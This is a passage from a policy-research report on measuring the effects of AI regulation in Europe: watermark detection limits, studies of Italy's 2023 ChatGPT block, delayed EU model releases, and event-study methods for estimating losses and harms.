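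A third possible outcome is how often teachers, editors or platforms recognise machine-written text, or how often writers admit to using AI. This is closest to the purpose of the duty, but for now few people can read the marks. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector case by case. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October, but it covers images, video and audio, not text (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). A study of detection may have to treat the introduction of the marks and the release of usable detectors as separate events.

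### How much a detector can find

OpenAI's published tests show limits on detection, and therefore on any effect that depends on it. With a target of wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked texts, the company's detector recognised about 80 percent of watermarked psychology passages at 200 tokens and about 95 percent at 400 tokens. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Detection fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words had been changed.

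Suppose European students hand in 1,000 essays from ChatGPT, half of them unedited and half with a quarter of the words changed. A detector that catches 80 percent of the unedited essays and 17 percent of the edited ones would flag 485. If one school in ten has access to the detector, it would flag about 49. Even if every flagged student stopped using ChatGPT, fewer than 5 percent of the students would change their behaviour, and a study would need a large sample to detect the change.

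In independent tests, OpenAI's method, textGrain, was about as strong as SynthID, a version of which Claude uses. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta and promote their own watermark, tested both on a small open model with 200-token answers. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and with settings that kept the answers equally varied, each watermark was detectable in 89 percent of answers. The rates fell to 67 percent for textGrain and 50 percent for SynthID under speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. OpenAI's recipe for speculative decoding raised textGrain's rate to 84 percent but made generation less efficient. Laboratory figures measured without speculative decoding may therefore be too optimistic for companies that use it.

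textGrain may be particularly vulnerable to editing. Older methods can let the key determine each word completely, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. textGrain lets the key remove only a set fraction of the randomness, which keeps answers varied but leaves less evidence in each word. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that this makes detection harder. They consider a text of n tokens where a fraction n⁻ᵖ of positions still carry the mark after editing and the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks as n⁻𐞥. In the basic version of textGrain, detection is possible in long texts only if p + q is below 1/2. Aaronson's older scheme requires 2p + q to be below 1, which is easier to satisfy.

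With q at 0.25, the limits on p are 0.25 and 0.375. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these correspond to marks surviving at about 10 percent and 3 percent of positions. The theorem applies as text length approaches infinity, so the percentages indicate the size of the gap and are not exact thresholds. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the loss comes from how textGrain divides up its choices.

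### Where the comparison could go wrong

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when the treatment began. The consultancy Timewell (2026) could not confirm on 6 November that the watermark had reached users. If only half of European users had it during the "after" period, the estimate would be about half of the effect on those who did. A researcher with detector access could narrow down the start date without any usage data by sending the same prompts from European and American accounts every week and recording when the European answers begin to test positive. In August, Information Age expected OpenAI to apply the new rules worldwide, so some American users may have reacted to a watermark that never reached them, which would distort the non-European baseline.

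Text crosses borders more easily than accounts do. This hardly affects ratings, which stay with the user who gave them, but it does affect measures of what readers do. Suppose 70 percent of the ChatGPT text that European publishers receive carries the mark, against 10 percent for American publishers. Comparing the two groups would recover only about 60 percent of the effect of marking everything, because their exposure differs by 60 percentage points. Users can also appear to be in another country. Sorting accounts by the country they were used from before October, instead of their current location, prevents people who dodge the mark from moving into the comparison group. This makes the estimate smaller but keeps the groups comparable.

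The main comparison should exclude API customers because they choose whether to switch the watermark on. A company that does so probably has European clients or a legal department that worries about the Act, so it would differ from other companies even without the watermark. ChatGPT and Claude also attract different users, who may do different amounts of coding. That difference cancels out if it is stable, but not if it changes during the same weeks, for example because OpenAI releases a popular coding feature later in Europe than elsewhere. With only one treated developer in one treated bloc, a researcher could not separate the effect of such an event from that of the watermark.

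The companies hold nearly all the data. A triple difference on ratings requires comparable records from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. Outsiders can run surveys or count app downloads, but these measure chatbot use much less precisely. OpenAI could learn far more on its own by giving the watermark to randomly chosen European accounts first during the rollout and comparing them with European accounts still waiting for it. It would not need data on American users or Claude for this comparison.

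## Studies of Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

For four weeks in spring 2023, people in Italy could not use ChatGPT, while people in the rest of the EU could. Unlike a watermarking requirement, which leaves users with access to ChatGPT, the block removed that access entirely. Economists have studied it more closely than any other case of a frontier service being unavailable in one country, but their results are hard to reconcile.

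### How Italy lost and regained the service

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Press reports of the fault led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, and ChatGPT became unavailable there on 31 March. On 12 April, the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its use of personal data, respect people's rights over that data and establish a legal basis for training on it. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

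Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, give the main reasons for treating the block as a natural experiment. The Garante acted to enforce privacy law, not because of ChatGPT's effect on the Italian economy. No professional group had lobbied for the block, and the press had not predicted it. Many Italians were already using ChatGPT, so losing access could affect them. Programmers in Italy therefore lost access for reasons unrelated to their work, while programmers in France kept it.

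The timing of the block was therefore close to random, but Italy is a single treated unit, like the EU under the AI Act, and the first week of the block ran up to Easter. Many people also expected ChatGPT to return. A programmer who put a task off until May would seem less productive in April and more productive later, which would not happen under a permanent block.

### The first days on GitHub

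Most of the research uses GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, and many users state where they live. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

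The 50 percent refers to releases, a rare kind of output in which a user publishes a finished version of a program for others to download. The researchers recorded whether each user published one on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4 percent. About 960 of the Italian users belonged to this group, so over two days the effect amounts to roughly 23 fewer cases of a user publishing a release that day. Total activity and the number of code changes did not fall significantly, nor did any measure for users without an organisation. Over the next three business days, the effect on releases was small and insignificant. Some Italian teams may have delayed publishing software for a few days, but the data do not show that Italian programmers did half as much work.

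A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it began. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, except that Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements.

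Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and a measure of how often projects accepted their proposed code rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners.

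Two checks weaken the result for beginners. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in accepted code is still clearly significant, but the rise in the main measure of output no longer is. The researchers also ran a placebo test comparing the last week before the block with the week before that. Acceptance of beginners' code in Italy fell by 0.6 points relative to the other countries between those two weeks. The main comparison starts from that low week, so a return to normal could account for about half of the reported gain.

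The overall results also depend on whether the analysis allows Italy its own time trend. The main analysis does, but such a trend is difficult to estimate from eight days of data. Without it, the block appears to have raised the chance of output among all Italian users by 5 percent, and there is no longer a fall in closed issues.

### Sixteen weeks on GitHub

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Its data include 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, with the Italians matched to similar users in the other two countries. It measures productivity as the sum of new projects, saved code changes and proposals to change other people's projects.

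By this measure, Italian productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the block and then returned to its earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues present this as the gain from having ChatGPT, but going from no access to access would be a slightly larger gain of 6.8 percent because the starting point is lower. Productivity fell by 15.2 percent among users with the newest quarter of accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change. The number of new programming languages that developers took up fell by 8.4 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Reviewing and discussing other people's code did not change significantly during the block, but was 9.6 percent above its earlier level after ChatGPT came back. This later increase is difficult to explain, since Italians had the same access before the block.

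The paper's weekly estimates of the fall were 7.9, 2.9, 0.7 and 7.4 percent in the four weeks of the block. The fourth week included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday and which France does not celebrate. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but this adjustment would not account for Italians who also took the Monday off.

Italian activity had also been falling relative to the other countries before the block, and was about 6 percent higher eight weeks before it than in the final week. None of these early differences is statistically significant on its own, but together they affect the result. Averaging the weekly figures gives a fall of about 6 percent compared with all eight earlier weeks and about 4 percent compared with the last four, and the lower figure seems safer.

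### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how investors responded to the block. They classified listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched them with European companies of similar size, profitability and industry. During the block, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for the same difference among the matched companies. Smaller and younger companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

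The 9 percent loss is far too large to measure what four weeks of access to ChatGPT was worth. A company valued at fifteen years of profits would lose only about 0.5 percent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared a longer block or stricter privacy enforcement in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits a lasting fear of regulation better than a temporary loss of access. Unrelated problems at Italian technology companies could also explain it.

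Their work on financial analysts uses a better comparison, between analysts in Italy and analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so any news about the company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block. A later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), added a test for machine-written text and found that AI use among analysts in Italy fell. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The fall in AI use shows that the block changed behaviour, which the GitHub studies had to assume.

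| Study | Treated group | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 1,786 GitHub users | Users in Austria and France | Two working days on each side, then three more | Chance of a release halved for two days in one subgroup |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Italians among 36,358 GitHub users | Users in Austria, France and Spain | Four working days on each side | No clear overall change; newer users did better |
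| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Italians among 88,022 GitHub users | Users in France and Portugal | 16 weeks | Productivity down 6.4 percent; newest users down 15.2 percent |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | Listed companies exposed to AI | Less exposed and matched European companies | 31 March to 28 April | About 9 percent loss of relative value |

### Why the GitHub results differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly to time. Software projects take weeks, so four days may be too short to show what developers lose. This is reasonable in general but does not fit Bonabi and colleagues' own estimates, which show the largest fall in the first week. In their second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied four working days of that same week and found no fall.

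How each paper measured output probably matters more. The second paper mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day. By that measure, a programmer who went from twenty code changes a day to ten would count as unaffected. Bonabi and colleagues counted the changes, so they would record a 50% drop.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts on a logarithmic scale and still found that newer users did better. But that scale gives less weight to very active users, who dominate an ordinary average. If one programmer goes from 1 code change to 2 and another goes from 50 to 45, the total falls by 8 percent, but the average of the two percentage changes is a gain of 45 percent. Activity on GitHub is very uneven, so two sensible methods could give opposite signs for the same data.

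The studies also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is about half their sample and includes accounts up to six years old, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter of theirs. ChatGPT may have helped complete newcomers and hindered people with a few years' experience, but neither paper tests this.

For users as a whole, both results are compatible with a fall of 3 percent, as far as such different measures can be compared. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −10 to −2 percent for Bonabi and colleagues, and from about −4 to +9 percent for the second paper's main measure of output. For beginners, the intervals do not overlap, and it remains unclear whether losing ChatGPT hurt them. All these intervals are too narrow, because both teams calculated them from differences between individual users, even though Italy is a single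 treated unit.

### What evasion does to the estimate

Users in Italy could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on 3 April, the first working day of the block, and subsided over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by nearly 10 percent that week. Search data don't measure how many people used a VPN, and nobody knows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

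Evasion shrinks the estimated effect because people who still have access to ChatGPT are counted among those who lost it. Suppose 40 percent of Italian developers used ChatGPT and each of them would produce 20 percent less without it.

| ChatGPT users who evade the block | Developers who lose ChatGPT | Fall in average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8% |
| Half | 20% | 4% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 2% |

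ChatGPT is equally useful in every row, but the estimated fall ranges from 8 to 2 percent. Working backwards from a real estimate is just as uncertain. If 40 percent of developers used ChatGPT, a fall of 6.4 percent means each person who lost it produced 16 percent less if nobody evaded the block, and 32 percent less if half of them did. Outdated locations on GitHub profiles also shrink the estimated fall, since a programmer who has moved from Rome to Berlin still counts as Italian but kept access to ChatGPT.

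Both teams therefore think their results understate the true effect, but that holds only if evading the block takes no time or effort. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the brief fall in releases came from the time people spent looking for a way around the block. If 40 percent of developers used ChatGPT, and each of them evaded the block but lost half a day out of the first four working days, output would fall by 5 percent over those days even though nobody lost access for long. The estimate would then measure the time lost to setting up a VPN.

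Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out evasion of the block by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, and found similar effects. But searches for VPNs peaked that week, so the test does little to rule out evasion. If evasion had spread steadily, the estimated effect should have shrunk over the month. It shrank for three weeks, then returned almost to its first-week level in the fourth.

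Some users can evade a block more easily than others. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, as Bertomeu and colleagues point out, while a self-employed programmer can install one in minutes. This may be why the first GitHub paper found an effect only among users with an organisation. It also makes volunteers on GitHub a poor guide to how a block would affect a bank or a hospital.

Some users may have switched to another AI tool, which would also make the loss look smaller. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude not until May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported,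 and by 8.5 percent in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat these declines as similar and see no evidence of substitution. The difference is within the margin of error, but some switching to Copilot would also produce a smaller decline in the languages it fully supported.

People also evade longer-lasting restrictions. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched scientific preprints for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". By August 2023 they found signs of its use in about 12.6 percent of preprints, and use was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI restricts access, including China and Russia. This doesn't show that restrictions encourage use, because researchers who are not native speakers of English have more reason to want help with it. But a study that assumed Chinese scientists did not use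 ChatGPT would be badly wrong. Researchers who compare countries with and without a service need to measure how many people use it in each, as Bertomeu and colleagues did for analysts.

### What the block reveals about regulation

The Italian studies estimate the effect of access to a model. Comparing countries suits this question because access differed between Italy and its neighbours. The comparison cannot show how the GDPR affected ChatGPT, because France, Austria, Spain and Portugal were also subject to the regulation that the Garante was enforcing. A fall in Italian coding therefore reflects the weeks in which OpenAI did not offer the service rather than the effect of complying with the GDPR.

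None of the studies measured whether the Garante's demands made ChatGPT safer or more private. To measure that, a study would need to track different outcomes, such as leaks of personal data, the number of children using the service, or how often people succeeded in keeping their data out of training. It would also need a comparison jurisdiction where those demands did not change ChatGPT.

OpenAI extended at least some of the changes well beyond Italy. According to a Garante statement reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the company gave additional information to European users and non-users and, in some cases, to people outside Europe. This included a page on ChatGPT's website, readable anywhere in the world, about the personal data used in training. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes the page as addressed to users and non-users. OpenAI also agreed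 to tell people that they could object to the use of their data for training, according to MLex's *OpenAI's ChatGPT unblocked in Italy after transparency, rights pledges* (2023). The Garante announced the new rights as being for Europeans, not only Italians. Bertomeu and colleagues add that, before it returned to Italy, OpenAI introduced age checks to keep out children under 13, though how widely it applied them is less clear.

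The right comparison country would therefore depend on which change is being studied. No country could serve as an untreated comparison for the website page. France would be useless for studying the rights over training data, because the carry-over share would be close to 1, but the United States might work if OpenAI did not offer Americans the same rights. Before choosing a comparison for the age checks, a researcher would have to test the sign-up process in each country.

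The studies are more useful for estimating the harm from withdrawing a model, which the EU's AI Office can now order, but they are only a rough guide because they cover a four-month-old chatbot and users who expected to get it back. An EU-wide withdrawal could last longer and affect people who depend on AI far more than programmers did in 2023. It would also remove the comparison group these studies used, because the neighbouring countries that kept access in 2023 would lose it too.

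## Models released late in the EU or not at all

When a developer withholds a model from the whole EU, researchers have to use Britain and the United States for comparison. Developers have withheld or delayed models dozens of times, so researchers have far more cases to study than Italy's block of ChatGPT gave them. But the developer usually decides what to withhold and for how long, whereas in Italy a regulator's order set the timing.

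### 375 releases by four developers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The paper covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each one reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all.

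| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases late or missing | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web app only) | None |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. People in the EU had to wait for the top-scoring model only once in eight years.

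GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases in total. This figure appears to add the EU and UK cases together, since 11 percent and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26. A model that was late in both markets would then count twice. The number of separate models could range from about 41, if every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, to 68, if none was late in both.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three are in neither group. If all 12 cases not attributed to regulation were in the EU, regulation was the main cause of about 29 of the EU's 41 cases. If all 12 were in Britain, it was the main cause of all 41. European regulation therefore delayed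 or blocked between 8 and 11 percent of the four companies' releases in the EU.

Public explanations for a delay presumably come mostly from the company responsible, which may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that its product was unfinished. This could inflate the 56. But regulation would still be the main cause of at least half the cases unless GovAI misattributed 23 or more of them, which seems unlikely.

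Most of the regulatory cases concern data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to face greater barriers than text models. Britain has nearly the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how the rules apply to language models. If so, the difference between Britain and the EU comes mostly from how authorities apply the law.

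The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. Its duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten of the 96 months in the data, and the Commission could not yet impose fines in any of those months. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

Delays have become rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no public release that reached the EU or the UK late. If each release had still had an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late, the chance of seeing no delays there would be about 10 percent for 20 releases and about 1 percent for 40. The decline in delays is probably real if the four companies released dozens of models in those months.

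Press coverage sometimes overstated what the data showed. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reported that EU rules were stalling AI adoption, but GovAI measured only release dates. An EU company waiting for one model may be using a rival's in the meantime.

### How a delay can disappear from the data

Comparing release dates means assuming that, without European rules, Europeans would have got the model on the American release date. The nine non-regulatory cases show one problem with this assumption, because a developer that is short of servers may launch at home first regardless of the law.

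The carry-over described in earlier sections also affects release dates. Suppose a model is ready on 1 March, but legal checks for the EU take 30 days. If the developer launches in the US immediately, a comparison of release dates shows a 30-day delay in the EU. If it prefers a single worldwide launch and waits until 31 March, the comparison shows no delay, even though EU rules have delayed the model by 30 days everywhere.

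The decline in EU release delays is hard to interpret. GovAI suggests that delays fell because companies built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified the rules. A better compliance department might finish the European checks sooner, or it might build them into the schedule for every launch, which would remove the regional gap without making the checks faster. Release dates alone cannot show which happened, but a developer's internal schedule could if it recorded when the model was otherwise ready.

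Researchers also have to decide what counts as a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of models with downloadable weights, recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when people can use it on the developer's servers, when the weights become public, and when a given kind of user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and made it available on its own servers the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. A university that needed to run the model on its own machines had to wait for the weights and then find enough hardware. Researchers who recorded only the announcement date would put the start of treatment too early for such a university.

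### Claude 3 Opus and Meta's missing models

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in the United States in March 2024. European developers could build products on it through the API from the first day, but people in the EU could not use it in the Claude web app until 71 days later, when the app itself launched there in May. A researcher who looked for a change that month would therefore be measuring the arrival of a new chatbot, including its smaller models, and not just Opus. Europeans also had ChatGPT throughout, so the delay deprived them only of the advantage of Claude's app over the next best one available.

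Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reported in 2024 that Meta would not offer its upcoming Llama model for text, images, audio and video in the EU. A spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta planned to publish the model under an open licence, so people elsewhere could download it, run it themselves and send copies of the weights to Europe. The refusal was therefore mainly a legal barrier, which would probably deter a bank with a legal department but might not deter a hobbyist.

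TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. These are different treatments, because the missing models mainly affected companies and researchers who would have built with them, while the delayed chatbots affected people who already used Meta's apps every day. Averaging the two effects would give a poor estimate for both groups.

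A product released in the United States may not be available in every state. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes a Meta test of facial recognition for checking users' identities that excluded the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois. This was a safety feature rather than a frontier model, but it shows why a single US release date can mislead. A researcher comparing the EU with the whole United States would have wrongly counted more than 40 million people in Texas and Illinois as having access to the feature.

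### An event study with two events

An event study aligns observations by the time since an event and tracks how the gap between the treated and comparison groups changes over time. A late EU release provides two such events. The American launch should open a gap between Europeans and people who have the model, which the European launch should then close.

In a hypothetical example, a developer launches an image model in the United States and Britain in March and in the EU in May. The outcome measured is the number of jobs a freelance designer finishes per month.

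| | Before any launch | During the EU's wait | After the EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 53 | 54 |
| Britain | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| EU | 46 | 47 | 50 |

During the wait, the EU's change relative to Britain is (47 − 46) − (51 − 48) = −2 jobs. After the European launch, it is (50 − 46) − (52 − 48) = 0. Waiting therefore reduces work by an estimated 2 jobs per designer per month, and the return to zero makes this estimate more believable. If the gap had stayed at −2 long after the European launch, something other than access would probably have caused it, though researchers should allow Europeans some time to learn the new tool before drawing that conclusion. This check requires a European launch, so it can't be done for a model that has not been released in the EU, as Llama 4 had not been when TechRepublic wrote.

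Britain is a useful comparison for the EU because it has nearly the same data protection law and many of the same trading partners. GovAI's percentages suggest that at least a dozen models reached Britain on time but came late to the EU or not at all. Other models were late in both places. If those delays caused EU outcomes to fall behind American ones, British outcomes should fall behind too. If they don't, the model's absence is probably not the cause.

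Language differences are one weakness of comparing the EU with Britain. A developer that has tested a product only in English might launch in Britain before Poland for reasons unrelated to regulation, and people in Poland may gain less from an English-language product. Comparing Britain with Ireland, an EU country where most people speak English, would avoid this problem. But Ireland has only about five million people, and an unusually large share of its economy depends on American technology companies, so it would be an unreliable stand-in for the EU.

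### When companies choose what to delay

The event study assumes that EU outcomes would have followed British ones if the model had arrived on time. This assumption is less secure than in the Italian case, because a company deciding on an EU launch considers the kind of outcome a researcher wants to measure, such as how many people there would use the product. If the company holds a product back because EU demand is already weakening, the decline will look like a result of the delay.

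Developers' choice of which releases to delay also limits what the estimate applies to. Suppose a developer has four new features that would raise European users' output by 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent. It delays the first because the legal work would cost more than the feature would earn. An event study of that delay could correctly find an effect of 1 percent, but the average over all four features is 4 percent. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the delays for its number of releases, so a pooled estimate would also give extra weight to Meta's products and users.

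Image, audio and video models face greater barriers in the EU, which creates a similar limit. Researchers could learn a good deal from delays to these products about designers, translators or people who use voice assistants, but much less about the uses that worry most safety researchers. Those uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities or planning work with dangerous pathogens, depend mainly on text and code.

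API access weakens the treatment. If half the Europeans who would have used the Claude 3 Opus app reached the same model through other companies' products, and the model raised users' output by 6 percent, the average loss across the group would be only 3 percent. Some people also get around location blocks, as Italians did in 2023. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing outcomes tied to the version that was unavailable. For Claude 3 Opus, individuals' use of chatbot apps would be a reasonable outcome, but the output of European software companies would be a poor one because those companies could use the API.

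Other European rules may also take effect while Europeans wait for a delayed model. The main duties under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, began to apply on 7 March 2024, three days after Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus. A change in how Europeans used Google or Apple products that spring could come from that law, from the absence of the Claude app, or from both. Claude's arrival in Europe in May helps separate the two causes, because the Digital Markets Act continued to apply. A change that began in March and ended when Claude arrived would suggest that Claude's absence caused it, but a lasting change would be hard to attribute to either cause.

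### What 71 days can reveal about rare harms

Event studies work best with frequent events, such as jobs finished or hours of use, and serious harms are much rarer. If the EU normally has five serious AI incidents a year, a 71-day delay would contain 5 × 71 / 365, or about 0.97, on average. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.97), or about 38 percent. Seeing no incidents during the delay would therefore be unsurprising even if the delay had no effect.

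| Share of incidents the delay prevents | Expected incidents in 71 days | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 38% |
| A fifth | 0.78 | 46% |
| Half | 0.49 | 61% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

The second row is more realistic than the last, because people who lack one chatbot can still cause harm with another. The chance of a quiet period rises only from 38 to 46 percent, so observing one would hardly help a researcher decide whether the delay had prevented anything.

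Even with a comparison group, the study would almost always fail to detect the effect of a delay that prevented every incident in the EU. Suppose the comparison group is the same size as the EU, has the model, and has the same underlying rate of five incidents a year. To reach the customary 5 percent threshold in a one-sided test, the group would need at least five incidents during the 71 days while the EU had none, because if the delay had no effect, four incidents would all fall in the comparison group about 6 percent of the time. The group would average 0.97 incidents over 71 days, so it would have five or more in only about one such period in 300.

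A longer delay makes an effect easier to detect, but only if the missing product would have caused much of the harm. At the same rate of five incidents a year, 7.5 would be expected over the 18 months Europeans waited for Meta's chatbots, and a complete absence of incidents would be striking. But if those chatbots would have caused a tenth of the incidents, the delay would have prevented fewer than one.

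Pooling many delays also gives limited statistical power. If all 41 EU cases had lasted 71 days and none had overlapped, they would cover eight years and about 40 expected incidents. Random variation typically moves a count of that size by about 6 in either direction, so a reduction of a fifth, or 8 incidents, would be hard to distinguish from chance. The actual delays overlap and involve very different products, and some have no end date. Incidents may also cluster, which would make the count vary more.

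### Going without a model and getting a better one

Like the Italian studies, even a precise event study would estimate only the effect of access, not whether the rules behind the delay improved the product. Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of GovAI's authors, as saying that policymakers should take access delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. An event study could help them estimate the losses from delay, but they would need other evidence to estimate the benefits of the rules.

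The most direct evidence would come from comparing the product eventually released in the EU with the one Americans received at launch. If the two are identical, the rules delayed the product without improving it, although the company may have used the time to write documents or answer a regulator's questions. If the developer changed only the European version, researchers can compare the two versions, as they could with OpenAI's EU-only watermark. If it made the same changes everywhere before the European launch, researchers would have to compare the current American version with the original, which they could do only if someone had saved the original's answers.

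Waiting can also bring a benefit that the rules did not create. Suppose American users discover in March that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, and the developer corrects it in April. Europeans who get the chatbot in May avoid the harm because Americans found the problem first. If the United States had adopted the same rule and waited just as long, both populations might have encountered the fault in May. A study that credited European regulation with this benefit would wrongly suggest that every country could gain by waiting.

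### Legal caution or bargaining

Companies generally present delays as caution. They say their lawyers cannot tell whether a product is lawful in Europe and a mistake could lead to a large fine, so it is sensible to wait. The difference between Britain and the EU fits this explanation, because the law is much the same in both places and companies delay more often in the EU, where enforcement is tougher. Meta's facial-recognition test also fits, because it left out Texas and Illinois as well as the EU. Excluding the two states would not help a company put pressure on Brussels, but worry about regulators would be a reason to exclude them.

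A delay can also be a bargaining move. Withholding a popular product from Europeans gives politicians a reason to loosen the rules, especially if the company publicly blames those rules. Meta announced its decision to withhold the multimodal Llama model from the EU months before the launch, and its spokesperson complained about the regulatory environment in general without naming a duty that Meta could not meet. Meta also stood to lose little direct revenue, because it gives away Llama's weights. This doesn't prove that Meta was bargaining, since a cautious company might have done the same.

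BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, and noyb, a privacy campaign group, place the responsibility on developers. TechRepublic reports that both groups say developers need to build products that protect customers' safety and privacy. If they are right, much of the delay attributed to regulation is the time companies need to make their products lawful, which they could have done from the start. GovAI's coding would still count such a case as regulatory, and reasonably so, because the company would have launched earlier without the rule.

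Companies and commentators do not always blame the same law for delays. Taylor Wessing notes that explanations for late products in 2024 cited the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. GovAI's later review found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. A researcher relying on the explanations given at the time could therefore attribute a delay to the wrong law.

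An event study would also err in opposite directions under the two readings. In the example with four features, a cautious company delays the one that carries the most legal risk for the least revenue, perhaps the one worth 1 percent. A bargaining company has a reason to withhold the one worth 10 percent, because Europeans would miss it most. The study would understate the loss from European regulation in the first case and overstate it in the second, because the average feature was worth 4 percent in both.

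Researchers could look at what happened just before each delay ended. A launch that follows new guidance from a data protection authority, or a change to the product, suggests that the company delayed out of caution. A launch of an unchanged product soon after legislators promise to weaken a rule is more consistent with the company using the delay to bargain, though such a promise also lowers the legal risk. In many cases, the company's lawyers and lobbyists probably favoured the same delay for different reasons.

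### American export controls

In June 2026, Europeans lost access to a frontier model because of an American order. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either version or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

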